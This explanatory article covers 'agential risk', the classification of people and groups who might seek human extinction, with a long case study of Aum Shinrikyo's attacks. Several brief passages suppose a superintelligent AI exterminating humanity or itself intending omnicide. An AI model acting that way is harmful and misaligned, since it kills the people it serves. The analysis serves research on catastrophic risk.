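# Agential risk: who might want to end humanity, and how dangerous they are

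## What is an agential risk?

Agential risk is the part of the danger to humanity's survival that depends on who gets hold of a technology capable of ending the species, what they want, and what mistakes they might make with it. The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, introduced the term in a series of articles in 2016. Researchers had by then spent about twenty years cataloguing ways the world might end. They listed mostly weapons, diseases and machines, and Torres complained that hardly anyone had asked who would use them.

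The wider field takes its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or cut down its potential drastically and for good. The permanence matters a great deal here. Bostrom put a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, among the disasters that humanity could endure, because the survivors could eventually recover. An existential catastrophe, then, is an event that causes human extinction or permanently and severely reduces humanity's prospects. (Bostrom's own wording is a little looser. As the philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out in a comment to Torres, killing everyone need not count under it, if the killing served to spread some other flourishing life from Earth across space.)

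### Agents and tools

The technologies that worry Torres are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for good or harm. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power plant can also enrich it for a bomb. The gene-editing technique CRISPR might help a scientist cure a disease or a terrorist create one. A government cannot ban such technologies without losing their benefits. Torres (2016) argued in *Agential Risks* that many of them are becoming both more powerful and easier to obtain, so the number of people able to do serious harm keeps growing.

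That article, the longest of the 2016 pieces, defines a tool as any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. An agent is any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, so a sufficiently capable AI system would be an agent too. A tool destroys nothing until an agent uses it, since someone has to engineer the pandemic or launch the missile. Torres called this dangerous combination an "agent-tool coupling". An estimate of the danger based on only the agent or only the tool will be wrong.

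The claim does not cover every existential risk, since some, such as asteroid impacts, need no agent. Writing on a forum as philosophytorres, Torres agreed that natural hazards are "non-agential", and said the same of coordination failures such as climate change. Climate change is a less clear exception than an asteroid because people cause it through their choices, though hardly any of them choose the result. Critics who think powerful institutions are more dangerous than would-be destroyers start from roughly this observation.

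Torres's case for studying agents rests on a thought experiment about two worlds. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the more detailed version. World A has many kinds of weapon powerful enough to destroy it, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. People who consider only the weapons would prefer to live in B. If they learn that A is inhabited by peaceniks and B by psychopaths, they would prefer A, even though the weapons are the same.

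Torres chose two populations as unlike each other as possible, so the example shows that differences between agents could far outweigh differences between arsenals, but not whether they do on Earth, which has only one population. Torres anticipated a similar objection, that we could just study technology, since it has changed enormously in the last 30,000 years while humans have hardly changed. Torres replied that studying agents may reveal ways of reducing the risk that nobody would find by studying tools. For example, someone who wants every person dead has reason to seek a weapon with all-or-nothing effects, while someone who only wants industrial society to fall has reason to avoid one. A security agency that knew which kind of person it was dealing with would know better which materials to watch.

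### Terror and error

World A has a bigger problem, and it comes from Torres's own division of catastrophes into terror (intended) and error (unintended). An error could be an officer misreading an early-warning system and firing back at an attack that never happened, or a microbe escaping from a laboratory. Torres cites a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. If this can happen in a regulated, professional laboratory, Torres asks, what should we expect from hobbyists, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, handling microbes with almost no oversight?

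The *Bulletin* article gives a numerical example. Suppose that 500 of Earth's 10 billion people have access to a button that would destroy everything, and that each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The probability that none of them presses it in a decade is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the chance of disaster is over 99 percent per decade. With only 69 such people, it would be about 50 percent.

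The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation treats each person's slips as independent of everyone else's, which a safety catch fitted to every button would change. But on the same figures, if world A, where virtually everyone has access, has 10 billion inhabitants, they will produce about nineteen accidental presses a minute, and its peaceful population will not survive the first hour. World B, with a quarter as many people with access to its weapon, is safer from accidents. Torres partly concedes this. *Agential Risks* accepts that error is the most likely end for the peaceful world, and in the *Bulletin* Torres remarked that moral character seems to have no connection with avoiding mistakes. So the conclusion that good people make a heavily armed world safe holds only for deliberate destruction.

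Torres and Bostrom seem to disagree about whether error or terror is the greater danger. Discussing self-replicating microscopic machines, Bostrom judged accidental misuse a smaller concern than malicious misuse, because responsible engineers could design the machines to prevent accidents, for instance by making them depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild. Torres thought that error could become a greater danger than terror if dangerous technologies became widely accessible. They differ mostly in who they assume will have the technology. Bostrom had careful engineers in mind, though he doubted that real conditions would always let them be careful, while Torres was considering what would happen if everybody had access.

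Terror and error also overlap in practice. A doomsday cult might accidentally release its pathogen while preparing a deliberate attack. A state that fires nuclear missiles to win a war has to guess how many it can use before the smoke and cold starve everyone, including its own people, and it may guess wrong. Bostrom noted that a government might even deliberately make its own weapons harder to control, because weapons that could go off by accident frighten an enemy more.

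### Who could want extinction

Deliberate destruction can have different aims. Torres splits existential catastrophe into extinction, which ends the species, and stagnation, which leaves survivors in irreversible deprivation. The clearest example of stagnation is a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Bostrom had already explained that a collapse might be permanent because modern society may have used up too much of the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need to rebuild. He thought a permanent collapse much less likely than sudden extinction.

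Torres's stagnation category includes not only collapse but also a world dictatorship that never falls. It also depends on the transhumanist hope that humanity will one day raise its capacities beyond their natural limits. Someone who does not share that hope will count fewer outcomes as stagnation, and therefore fewer groups as threats.

Torres set two conditions for deliberate extinction. The agent must want every other human dead, and must not value its own survival afterwards. Torres called the first condition "omnicidal", the second "suicidal", and the two combined "true omnicide". It is simpler to call a person omnicidal if they want every human to die, including themselves, their family and their comrades. Someone who wants most people dead, or only civilization destroyed, is not omnicidal in this strict sense, however many people would die as a result. Some writers apply the word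 to events instead. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it.

Most well-known mass killers fail these conditions because they want some people to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not do by annihilating humanity. North Korea's rulers may dream of dominating the world, but a nuclear winter would ruin the harvests and leave them little to rule. Al-Qaeda wanted Western forces out of Muslim lands, an aim that presupposes Muslims living there. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, called this common thread "post-conflict group preservation" and found it even in Anders Breivik, the far-right killer who attacked alone and believed he was saving Norway from a Muslim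 takeover. Even suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots give up their own lives so that a group or nation can go on.

This is a good argument about typical cases, but it has a few weaknesses. It assumes that the agent is rational enough to foresee what its weapons could lead to, as Torres acknowledges in the case of North Korea. It also depends on reading an ideology correctly. The *Bulletin* article describes the Islamic State as a group that needs a Middle East to rule, while *Agential Risks* places it among the apocalyptic movements that lean towards omnicide. Finally, the argument considers only whether an agent intends extinction. A state that would never choose extinction can still cause it by accident, or can deliberately build the permanent dictatorship that Torres counts as stagnation.

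The condition about survival is not strictly necessary either. If a man killed everyone else and lived on alone, humanity would still end when he died. The condition is useful for ruling out groups, since nearly every group that fights for something wants some of its members to survive and enjoy it. It is no use for ruling out machines, because a superintelligent AI system, which Torres lists among the possible agents, could exterminate people and carry on without them.

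### The doomsday-button test

The doomsday-button test is whether a given person would press a button that kills everyone. In *Agential Risks*, Torres imagined a future in which every citizen of Earth could reach such a button, and asked what sort of person would push it. In a 2018 paper, Torres turned this scenario into a criterion by which the dangerous agents are those who would press the button.

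The test isolates motive. Everybody in the thought experiment can end humanity equally easily, so any difference in who presses the button must come from what people want. A penniless recluse and a president with a nuclear arsenal face the same choice. Outside the thought experiment, motive and capability are hard to distinguish. Somebody who has never tried to kill everyone may not want to, or may want to but lack the means, and their conduct so far will often look the same either way. Torres worries about the second group, who have been harmless because past technology was too limited.

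Because the test holds capability fixed, it is likely to pick out more people than would ever carry out a real attempt. Pressing a button takes a second and needs no accomplices, while a real attempt would probably take a long stretch of work, with plenty of time for second thoughts. No one can run the test, either. Torres infers dead people's answers from their diaries and actions, but for the living, a researcher has little to go on except what they say. Knutsson objected that Torres's list of people who had expressed omnicidal urges leaves out those who may want to kill everyone but have kept quiet.

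The button's effect also has to be defined strictly. Torres writes that Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, would probably have pushed a doomsday button, but describes the result as the end of technological civilization. Kaczynski wanted to end the industrial system and have people survive, and willingness to push a button that does that is no evidence of willingness to push one that causes extinction.

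### Where the idea came from

Parts of this were in print twenty years before Torres assembled them. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, and Times Higher Education's review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reproduced his list of threats. Nearly every entry, from nuclear war to asteroids to nanotechnology, is a technology or a natural hazard. But the list ends with a short group of motives, called "risks from philosophy", including religions, Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering). In *The end is nigh* (1996), a newspaper summary of the book, Leslie called ethical theories on which extinction is no tragedy a further threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". He also reported that several artificial intelligence researchers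 thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced every human being, and that at least one had announced he was working towards it.

Six years later Bostrom separated accidents from deliberate acts of destruction, but said little about who would commit those acts. He attributed the engineered virus in his paper to a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", grouping three very different kinds of people together. Torres complained about this vagueness in February 2016.

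Torres credited the pairing of terror with error to the astronomer Martin Rees, among others. Both words appear in the subtitle of Rees's book *Our final hour* (2003) and make up a chapter title. His main concern was that science was giving individuals more power. A reviewer in the South China Morning Post quoted his warning that catastrophe could come "through malign intent, or just through misadventure". In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article written to accompany the book, Rees added that the world would always have embittered loners, and that "just one such loner could be one too many". He was already considering the agent, though as a single figure with no particular beliefs.

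Torres's contribution was to insist that these figures differ and to start sorting them, in lists that grew during 2016. A second paper from 2018 surveyed actual individuals who had wished for the end of humanity or civilization. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, dates the approach to 2018, although the 2016 articles already contain the coupling, the two conditions and the buttons. The same chapter defines agential risks somewhat more narrowly than those articles did, as risks that arise when agents willing to destroy the world acquire the technological ability to do it. A careless hobbyist with a home laboratory who wishes nobody harm counted as an agential risk in 2016 but would not under the later definition.

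## How have scholars classified people who might want to end humanity?

Torres revised the list of dangerous agents several times, as well as the definition. The February 2016 list had "at least four possibilities", the first being artificial intelligence. By August there were five: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres included rogue states because one might set up a permanent world dictatorship, not because Torres expected them to choose extinction. In December Torres moved states to the group of agents who would probably not destroy the world on purpose, and added negative utilitarians to the group who might.

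The first of Torres's two 2018 papers lists six types of agent that might want to end humanity. Two of them, superintelligence and hostile extraterrestrials, are not human. The other four are apocalyptic terrorists, radical ecoterrorists, idiosyncratic actors (lone actors) and "misguided moral actors" (moral idealists).

### Sorting by motive

The four human types differ mainly in motive. Apocalyptic believers expect God or the cosmos to end the present world, and the active ones try to help. Environmental militants want to protect nature. Moral idealists would end humanity because an ethical theory seems to require it.

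Lone actors are hard to characterize as a group because their reasons have little in common except that few other people share them. Torres gave two examples, both from Colorado. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and would have killed far more if their largest bombs had gone off. In 2004, Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in a zoning dispute with his town, armoured a bulldozer and demolished a series of buildings, apparently taking care not to hurt anyone. Torres treated Harris and Klebold as models of someone who might kill everybody, and Heemeyer as a model of someone who might wreck civilization without wanting people dead. Torres also suspected that there are more potential lone actors than potential members of any other category.

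The terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, hardly bother to classify individuals. Among eight billion people, they argue, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate the rest, whether out of depression, delusion or some private system of belief. They are more interested in what could unite a group, because several people acting together are currently much more capable than one. People join ordinary terrorist groups for all sorts of reasons, including family duty, love affairs and thrills, but these would rarely persuade anyone to go along with the end of the world. That leaves ideology, and Kallenborn and Ackerman found three plausible candidates:

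- Cathartic utopians believe that a corrupt world must perish to make room for a better one.
- Extreme environmentalists want to extinguish humanity, or at least civilization, so that other life can flourish.
- Strong negative utilitarians would kill everyone to put an end to suffering.

These closely match Torres's believers, militants and idealists. The agreement slightly supports both schemes, but they share several of their main examples, so they are hardly independent. Kallenborn and Ackerman's "existential terrorism" is broader than omnicide because it includes attempts to bring about a global collapse of civilization.

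They further divide the cathartic utopians into passive believers, who only prepare for the end, and active ones, who think they have to cause it. Many active believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain. Only someone who accepts the death of every person is omnicidal in the strict sense, and such a believer might not describe the result as the end of humanity.

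Kallenborn and Ackerman think that "in most cases" the members of a group would all need a similar motive, but a leader could lie to the others about the plan. Laboratory staff might believe that they were developing a vaccine, or that they would be among the survivors. A group might then need only one member who wants to end humanity.

Of the three ideologies, strong negative utilitarianism has the thinnest record. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it. They retold their argument for a wider audience in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, where they could cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo for apocalyptic belief and RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s, for environmentalism. Their only negative utilitarian is fictional, a Dr. Louis Therman whose virus spreads harmlessly for years before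 it kills everyone. (In 2025, after both pieces appeared, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs out of a related belief, that bringing people into the world is wrong.)

### Sorting by aim

People with the same motive can want very different outcomes. Classifying by motive would group Ted Kaczynski, RISE and the Gaia Liberation Front together as environmental militants. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society but leave people alive. RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. The Gaia Liberation Front, according to its manifesto, regards humanity as an "alien species" and wants all of it gone from the planet.

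In the 2023 chapter, Torres therefore proposed a second classification based on aims. An agent might want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Torres described these aims as "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that someone's motive is a poor guide to their aim. A person can have several of these aims, but many people have only one as their ultimate goal.

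Apocalyptic war fits a little awkwardly with the other three aims, since hardly anyone wants such a war for its own sake. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, hoped that one would make him a new Christ. Treating the war as a separate aim makes sense mainly because people who want it may have only a vague or supernatural idea of what would follow, while a security agency could at least identify the war they were trying to start.

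Without a scheme like this, even specialists can confuse the aims. In CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of the Stanford conference where Torres presented these ideas, Paul Edwards says that Hitler, Stalin and Mao killed on a vast scale without seeking the death of all humans, while others, such as Asahara, did seek it. He adds that Asahara expected a faithful few to survive, which puts Asahara outside the strict definition too.

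The table combines the four motives with the four aims. It places people by the furthest aim they expressed, which is often far beyond anything they attempted.

| Motive | Kill most people | End civilization | Start an apocalyptic war | Cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believer | | | Aum Shinrikyo: sought a war that its faithful would survive | |
| Environmental militant | RISE: wanted to repopulate the Earth with its own members | Ted Kaczynski: wanted industry gone and people left | | Gaia Liberation Front: called for removing humanity in a manifesto |
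| Lone actor | | | | Eric Harris: wrote of killing mankind, attacked one school |
| Moral idealist | | | | A theoretical position; no known violent group |

Only two cases are in the last column, both because of what people wrote. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite the Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto but no attack. Harris killed people, but in 2016 Torres could only ask what would have happened if Harris and Klebold had extended their hatred from their schoolmates to the whole world. Harris's diaries are stronger evidence, because he wrote in them that he wanted to kill mankind. Aum, the only group here that carried out a mass attack with a chemical weapon, belongs in a different column. The empty cells show very little, because these are well-known examples rather than a systematic sample.

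A person's aim is also a better guide than their motive to the weapon they might choose. Torres expected self-replicating microscopic robots to appeal to a negative utilitarian but not to Kaczynski. That difference depends on what each wants left afterwards, so type alone would be a poor guide to the weapon chosen by an environmental militant who wanted no people left. Kallenborn and Ackerman reason similarly about RISE, which had to keep the Earth habitable for its own members.

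### Sorting by means, and by who intends to kill

Sorting agents by motive or aim does not separate those who have the means to destroy humanity from those who lack them. Soon after Torres's August 2016 article, the futurist Alexey Turchin published *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a chart that uses colour to show whether an agent exists, is willing and has the means. Red marks agents that already have the technology to destroy humanity, among which Turchin included superpowers and "arrogant scientists". Yellow marks agents that exist and are willing but lack the technology. Green marks hypothetical agents, such as a blackmailer who threatens the world with a doomsday weapon. Blue marks agents that will be dangerous only once much more powerful technology arrives, such as children who experiment with biology. Turchin left many agents white because they did not fit any of these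 categories.

Turchin thought that Torres had missed superpowers, which created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, which were leading the development of artificial general intelligence. He added people who work on preventing existential catastrophe, because they might cause a smaller disaster to avert a larger one or publish an idea that inspires a terrorist.

Turchin's more serious challenge to Torres is that motives may stop mattering. He expected technology to spread from superpowers to smaller and smaller agents, until millions of people had biological laboratories at home. At that stage, he argued, only the number of people with dangerous technology would matter. His argument holds for accidents, which do not depend on what anyone wants. It goes too far for deliberate destruction, since a million home laboratories would be much more dangerous if a thousand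 of their owners wanted everyone dead than if none did. Turchin himself suggested that society could try to influence the people if controlling the technology proves impossible.

The column for willingness can easily mislead. Turchin, for example, put the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in yellow alongside the Islamic State. The movement wants humanity to die out, but Torres notes that it rejects violence and coercion, so having a weapon would not make it a red agent. In 2025 Torres classified ethical views of extinction separately, as equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. Roughly, someone with an equivalence view thinks extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Someone with a further-loss view also counts what humanity would miss afterwards. A pro-extinctionist thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed, and can hold that opinion without being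 a danger to anyone.

Critch and Tsimerman classify events in which AI helps to kill everyone, rather than the people who might cause them. They first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths and, if so, whether it belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Because several answers can be true of one event, they assign it to the first category that fits. This rule keeps the categories from overlapping, but it hides some of the people involved. For example, if a government and a lone fanatic both intended to kill and both contributed, the event would go under states.

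Critch and Tsimerman also define intent far more broadly than Torres does. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who aims at one victim and hits another is still a murderer. If an attacker means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies, they call the result intentional omnicide. Torres would call a nuclear war that accidentally starved the whole world an error. Such a war would therefore count as deliberate destruction only under Critch and Tsimerman's definition, so anyone comparing estimates of how dangerous "intentional" actors are needs to know which definition each estimate uses.

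### Where the types overlap

Torres's types also overlap, and no rule assigns each agent to only one. Superintelligence and rogue states are kinds of entity, religious terrorism and ecoterrorism are motives, and the idiosyncratic category covers everyone else. Heemeyer is in the idiosyncratic category, although he said that God had asked him to carry out his attack. Kaczynski could fit several types, since he acted alone, fought for the environment and advocated what he called a "wilderness religion". Some scholars regard radical environmentalism itself as a new religious movement. Torres also describes a superintelligence that thinks God wants Earth purified of people, and another that exterminates humans to eliminate sadness, much as a negative utilitarian might.

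Overlap between categories does little harm in a checklist of dangers, but it matters more for counting, because a person who fits three categories might be counted three times. It can also lead to the wrong response. Suppose a militant works alone and thinks nature is sacred. An agency that files him under religion might watch congregations, and one that files him under ecology might watch activist groups, though he belongs to neither. Kallenborn and Ackerman avoid part of this problem by discussing individuals separately from groups, so they don't have to choose between classifying someone as a lone actor and classifying him by belief. A scheme that combined motive, aim and number of people involved would describe Kaczynski quite well, but it would have many more categories than there are known cases.

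### What the button test measures

The doomsday-button test doesn't avoid these problems, even though it concerns a single choice, because Torres changed the button to suit the person. Torres thought Harris and Klebold would plausibly have pushed a button that would destroy everything. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, wanted people to stop having children. Torres asked whether Lee would have pushed a button that would sterilise every human on Earth, and answered "Yes, probably." That button would eventually end humanity without killing anyone, so Lee might have pushed it but refused to push one that killed everyone. Torres's button for Kaczynski would end only technological civilization.

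These answers are all Torres's guesses, but the Finnish environmental activist Pentti Linkola described his own wishes. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote him as saying that if he had a button, he would "sacrifice myself without hesitating, if it meant millions of people would die". The remark is horrifying, but millions are a small fraction of humanity, so it does not show that he would press a button that killed everyone, as the doomsday-button test requires.

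It is hard to know how seriously to take remarks like this. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal*, a radical environmentalist magazine, printed an "urgent" request for research on a virus that would eliminate "Homo shiticus" and no other species. The wording alone doesn't show whether this was a sincere appeal, a provocation or a joke in poor taste. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future in which jokes and sincere threats become harder to tell apart. People compete to simulate atrocities for fun and treat talk of destroying humanity as humour, which gives them deniability, while a growing number come to sincerely want it.

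Even a truthful answer might change over time. Kallenborn and Ackerman list extreme depression, personal trauma and delusional instructions among the reasons an individual might want to kill everyone, and these can ease with time or treatment. Someone might press the button during a crisis and be horrified by the idea a month later. Beliefs that a person shares with a subculture and enjoys defending may last longer and even strengthen over the years. The test treats these two people alike, although only the second is likely to stay motivated through the work that a real weapon would require.

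### From words to actions

Kallenborn and Ackerman hope that knowing why someone might want to end humanity will help police and intelligence agencies identify the people most likely to try, and then look for signs of preparation. Research on ordinary lone terrorists gives some reason to doubt this. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) examined 152 people who had attacked alone since 11 September 2001. Sorting them by ideology revealed no distinct patterns of behaviour, so the researchers sorted them by what they did at the scene. They found 54 "maximum damagers", 37 "symbolic attackers", 27 "daredevils", 27 "attention seekers" and 7 "stallers", the last group being too small to analyse.

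This classification worked better. Symbolic attackers, who killed few people or none, typically had no earlier contact with extremists. Daredevils, who shot at police and officials and killed many, typically did not leak their plans. Some of the other contrasts, such as the number of deaths, may only reflect how the researchers formed the groups. An agency would learn which group an attacker belonged to only after the attack, so the classification is much more useful for explaining violence than for preventing it.

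The study does not rule out that omnicidal beliefs are different. A rifle can't kill everyone, so someone who wants that might take an interest in pathogens, even if ordinary ideologies are not linked to such an interest. But the surveys of omnicidal people cannot confirm this, because they cover only people who became notorious for violence or for what they wrote, with no comparison group of people who wrote similar things and then did nothing. If a hundred teenagers fill diaries with fantasies of killing mankind and one of them attacks, a survey of attackers will include that one diary and miss the other 99.

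Harris's case suggests that a person's most sweeping statement may be the least useful for predicting an attack. He wrote about killing mankind, but his bombs were in a school cafeteria with 488 students in it. If Torres was right that Harris wanted revenge on bullies, that grudge was a far better clue to where he would strike than his stated wish to see everyone dead.

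## Do apocalyptic religious groups want everyone to die?

Many religious people expect the world to end. Torres cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 percent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 Pew poll, 83 percent of people in Afghanistan and 68 percent in Turkey expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to return within their lifetimes. Such beliefs don't generally make people want to kill everyone. If they did, tens of millions of people in the United States alone would want to.

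Nearly all of these believers wait passively for the end. In *The study of terrorism and the problem of “apocalyptic”*, the religion scholar Justin Meggitt recalls a student who proudly told a class that the world would end in their lifetime, just as their father and grandfather had expected it to end in theirs. Jehovah's Witnesses have centred their teaching on the end of the world for generations and remain a stable, conservative organization.

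Most apocalyptic groups expect some people to be saved, usually themselves, though some believers accept that everyone must die. How much the hope of survival restrains a group depends on how it expects to be saved. A group that plans to wait out the disaster in a bunker has a reason to avoid any weapon that could reach it there, but a group that trusts God to protect it does not, and might release something that killed everyone, including its own members, while sincerely believing they would be spared.

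### How Aum Shinrikyo turned to killing

Much of the argument about apocalyptic groups is about Aum Shinrikyo, because it had both a doctrine about the end of the world and a weapons programme. Shoko Asahara founded it in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, a scholarly profile of the group, he taught at first that a coming catastrophe could still be averted if Aum brought enough people to enlightenment.

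Aum's killings began after its leaders hid the death of a member, who died in the autumn of 1988 during ascetic training that Asahara had ordered. When Shuji Taguchi, who had helped hide the death, decided to leave and speak out, Asahara had him killed. He justified this with a doctrine called *poa*, a word that originally referred to rituals that help a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth. Asahara argued that Taguchi would have earned himself aeons in hell by exposing Aum, so killing him first was a way of saving him. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for former members and members' families, along with his wife and infant son. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor whom Asahara chose for the killing, said he had felt elated to be picked.

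Aum taught that everybody living in the ordinary material world was building up karma that would take them to hell, so by the logic of *poa* it would be a kindness to kill any outsider. This is the closest Aum's doctrine came to an argument for omnicide, and it owes little to prophecy. It resembles the reasoning of a moral idealist, who would kill people for their own good. But the argument covered only outsiders and traitors, because loyal members were supposed to be escaping their karma by other means.

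Asahara's prophecies grew darker after he and other Aum members stood for parliament in February 1990, lost badly, and were ridiculed in the press. That spring, at a seminar on the island of Ishigaki, he announced that a global apocalypse was now inevitable and that only the few who followed him would survive. From then on, Aum was interested in saving only its own members. Asahara predicted that the final war would come in 1999, then moved the date to 1997, and then to 1995.

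In *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton drew on conversations with former members and explained what happened at Aum mainly through Asahara's psychology. He paid little attention to the order of events, which seems important. The first deaths and the doctrine that excused them came before the announcement that most of humanity was doomed, which suggests that the theology was partly a response to crimes the group had already committed. A megalomaniac leader may have been necessary, but Asahara had led the group for about four years before anyone died.

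### Scientists, germs and nerve gas

Aum may have had 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, and by 1995 about 1,100 were living in its communes as monastics. It was small for a new Japanese religion, but its members were unusually well educated. Senior members included a heart surgeon, a lawyer and several science graduates, among them Seiichi Endo, its leading biologist, and Masami Tsuchiya, who worked with him on the nerve gas sarin. Lifton describes a religion assembled from New Age thinking, ancient ritual and science fiction. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Aum attracted young graduates by promising them enlightenment and a part in transforming the world. Once inside, they also got rank and authority, and competed for Asahara's favour by suggesting people to kill.

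Aum set up secret laboratories in 1990. It tried and failed to spread botulism in Tokyo that year and again in 1993. In 1992 some members travelled to Congo to look for the Ebola virus. The group also sought nuclear weapons and, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, a machine for causing earthquakes. Its chemical programme was more successful, and by 1993 members were making sarin and singing songs in praise of it.

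Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues investigated why Aum's chemical and biological programmes turned out so differently. For a report from the think tank CNAS (2011), they interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders, some of them on death row, according to NTI, a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction. NTI also notes that earlier writers had largely neglected the failed biological work. Danzig's team concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the report's launch, he explains that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The columnist David Ignatius, in a passage that Lawfare reprinted, took the report as evidence that extremists are driven towards ever more toxic weapons. But Aum had tried germs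 before it ever made sarin, so it may simply have been searching for something that worked rather than escalating.

In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges handling a court case against it. The attack killed seven people, or eight by the Japanese government's later count. The authorities did not recognize at the time that Aum was responsible. In March 1995 Asahara learned that the police were about to raid his premises. On 20 March, during the morning rush hour, his followers released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The three lines they chose meet at Kasumigaseki, the station beside the national police headquarters.

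The Tokyo subway sarin attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to The Japan Times (2025) and Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (March 2026). Torres (2016) gives a lower toll of 12 dead, and *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's security intelligence agency (PSIA), gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, based on the number of victims who received benefit payments.

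Police raided Aum two days after the attack and arrested hundreds of members. Between 80 and 90 percent of members then left. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in July 2018. Many members, some quite senior, seem not to have known the extent of the weapons programme. This is a precedent for Kallenborn and Ackerman's worry that a leader could hide a plan from most of a group.

### Did Aum want to destroy the world?

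Kallenborn and Ackerman describe Aum as trying to incite an apocalyptic war, and Torres describes the subway attack as an attempt to "knock over the first domino of the apocalypse". A fair amount of evidence supports this. After 1990 Asahara taught that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, writes in *Globally Aum* (2012) that Aum tried to use practically every noxious weapon its laboratories produced. If so, the group showed very little restraint, and its incompetence kept the death toll down.

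The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer came to a different conclusion in the 2003 edition of *Terror in the Mind of God*. He interviewed members after the attack, some of them in prison, and found that they had not hoped for humanity's annihilation. They had expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and Aum to help them survive it. They believed the survivors would be people "with great karma" and those under the organization's protection, who would then rebuild the world and hold power in Japan.

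Interviews like these are not very strong evidence on their own. Former members of a notorious cult have good reason to remember themselves as people who expected to survive the apocalypse, and those who didn't know about the weapons could hardly have known what Asahara meant to do with them. He barely cooperated at his trial and never fully explained his intentions.

But some of what Aum did before the attack points the same way. In June 1994 it set up an alternative government with twenty-two ministries, each under a senior member, and gave Asahara the title of sacred ruler. A group that expected nobody to survive would have had no use for ministers. Its attacks also had fairly local purposes. The botulism was meant to punish voters for rejecting Aum, and the sarin in Matsumoto was aimed at judges. As for the subway, the World Religions and Spirituality Project thinks it more likely that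 Aum was trying to disrupt the police than that it was opening a cosmic war. If that is right, the most famous act of apocalyptic terrorism was largely an attempt to avoid arrest. (Aum may not have seen much difference, since it counted the police among its cosmic enemies.)

Both readings include survivors, so they are closer than they first appear. They differ on whether the group wanted to start the war or only to emerge from it dominant. A group that provokes a nuclear war while trusting in its karma could still end civilization, or even humanity, without wanting everyone dead.

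### A race war, a spacecraft and a caliphate

The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord was a far-right Christian militia in the United States. Its leader, James Ellison, believed that Christ would return only after a race war between white Europeans and everyone else, which gave him a reason to start one. He is better described as wanting an apocalyptic war, like Aum on the first reading. Some writers can easily imagine him pressing the doomsday button, but that would have been an odd choice, because the button would also kill the white people who were supposed to win.

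The members of Heaven's Gate, a UFO religion, harmed only themselves. They believed that aliens had planted humanity on Earth and were coming back to collect the few people who had evolved spiritually. They also believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that they could escape only by leaving their bodies. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves, expecting to board a spacecraft that was following the Hale-Bopp comet. They thought the rest of humanity was about to lose its planet, but they did not think it was their job to cause this.

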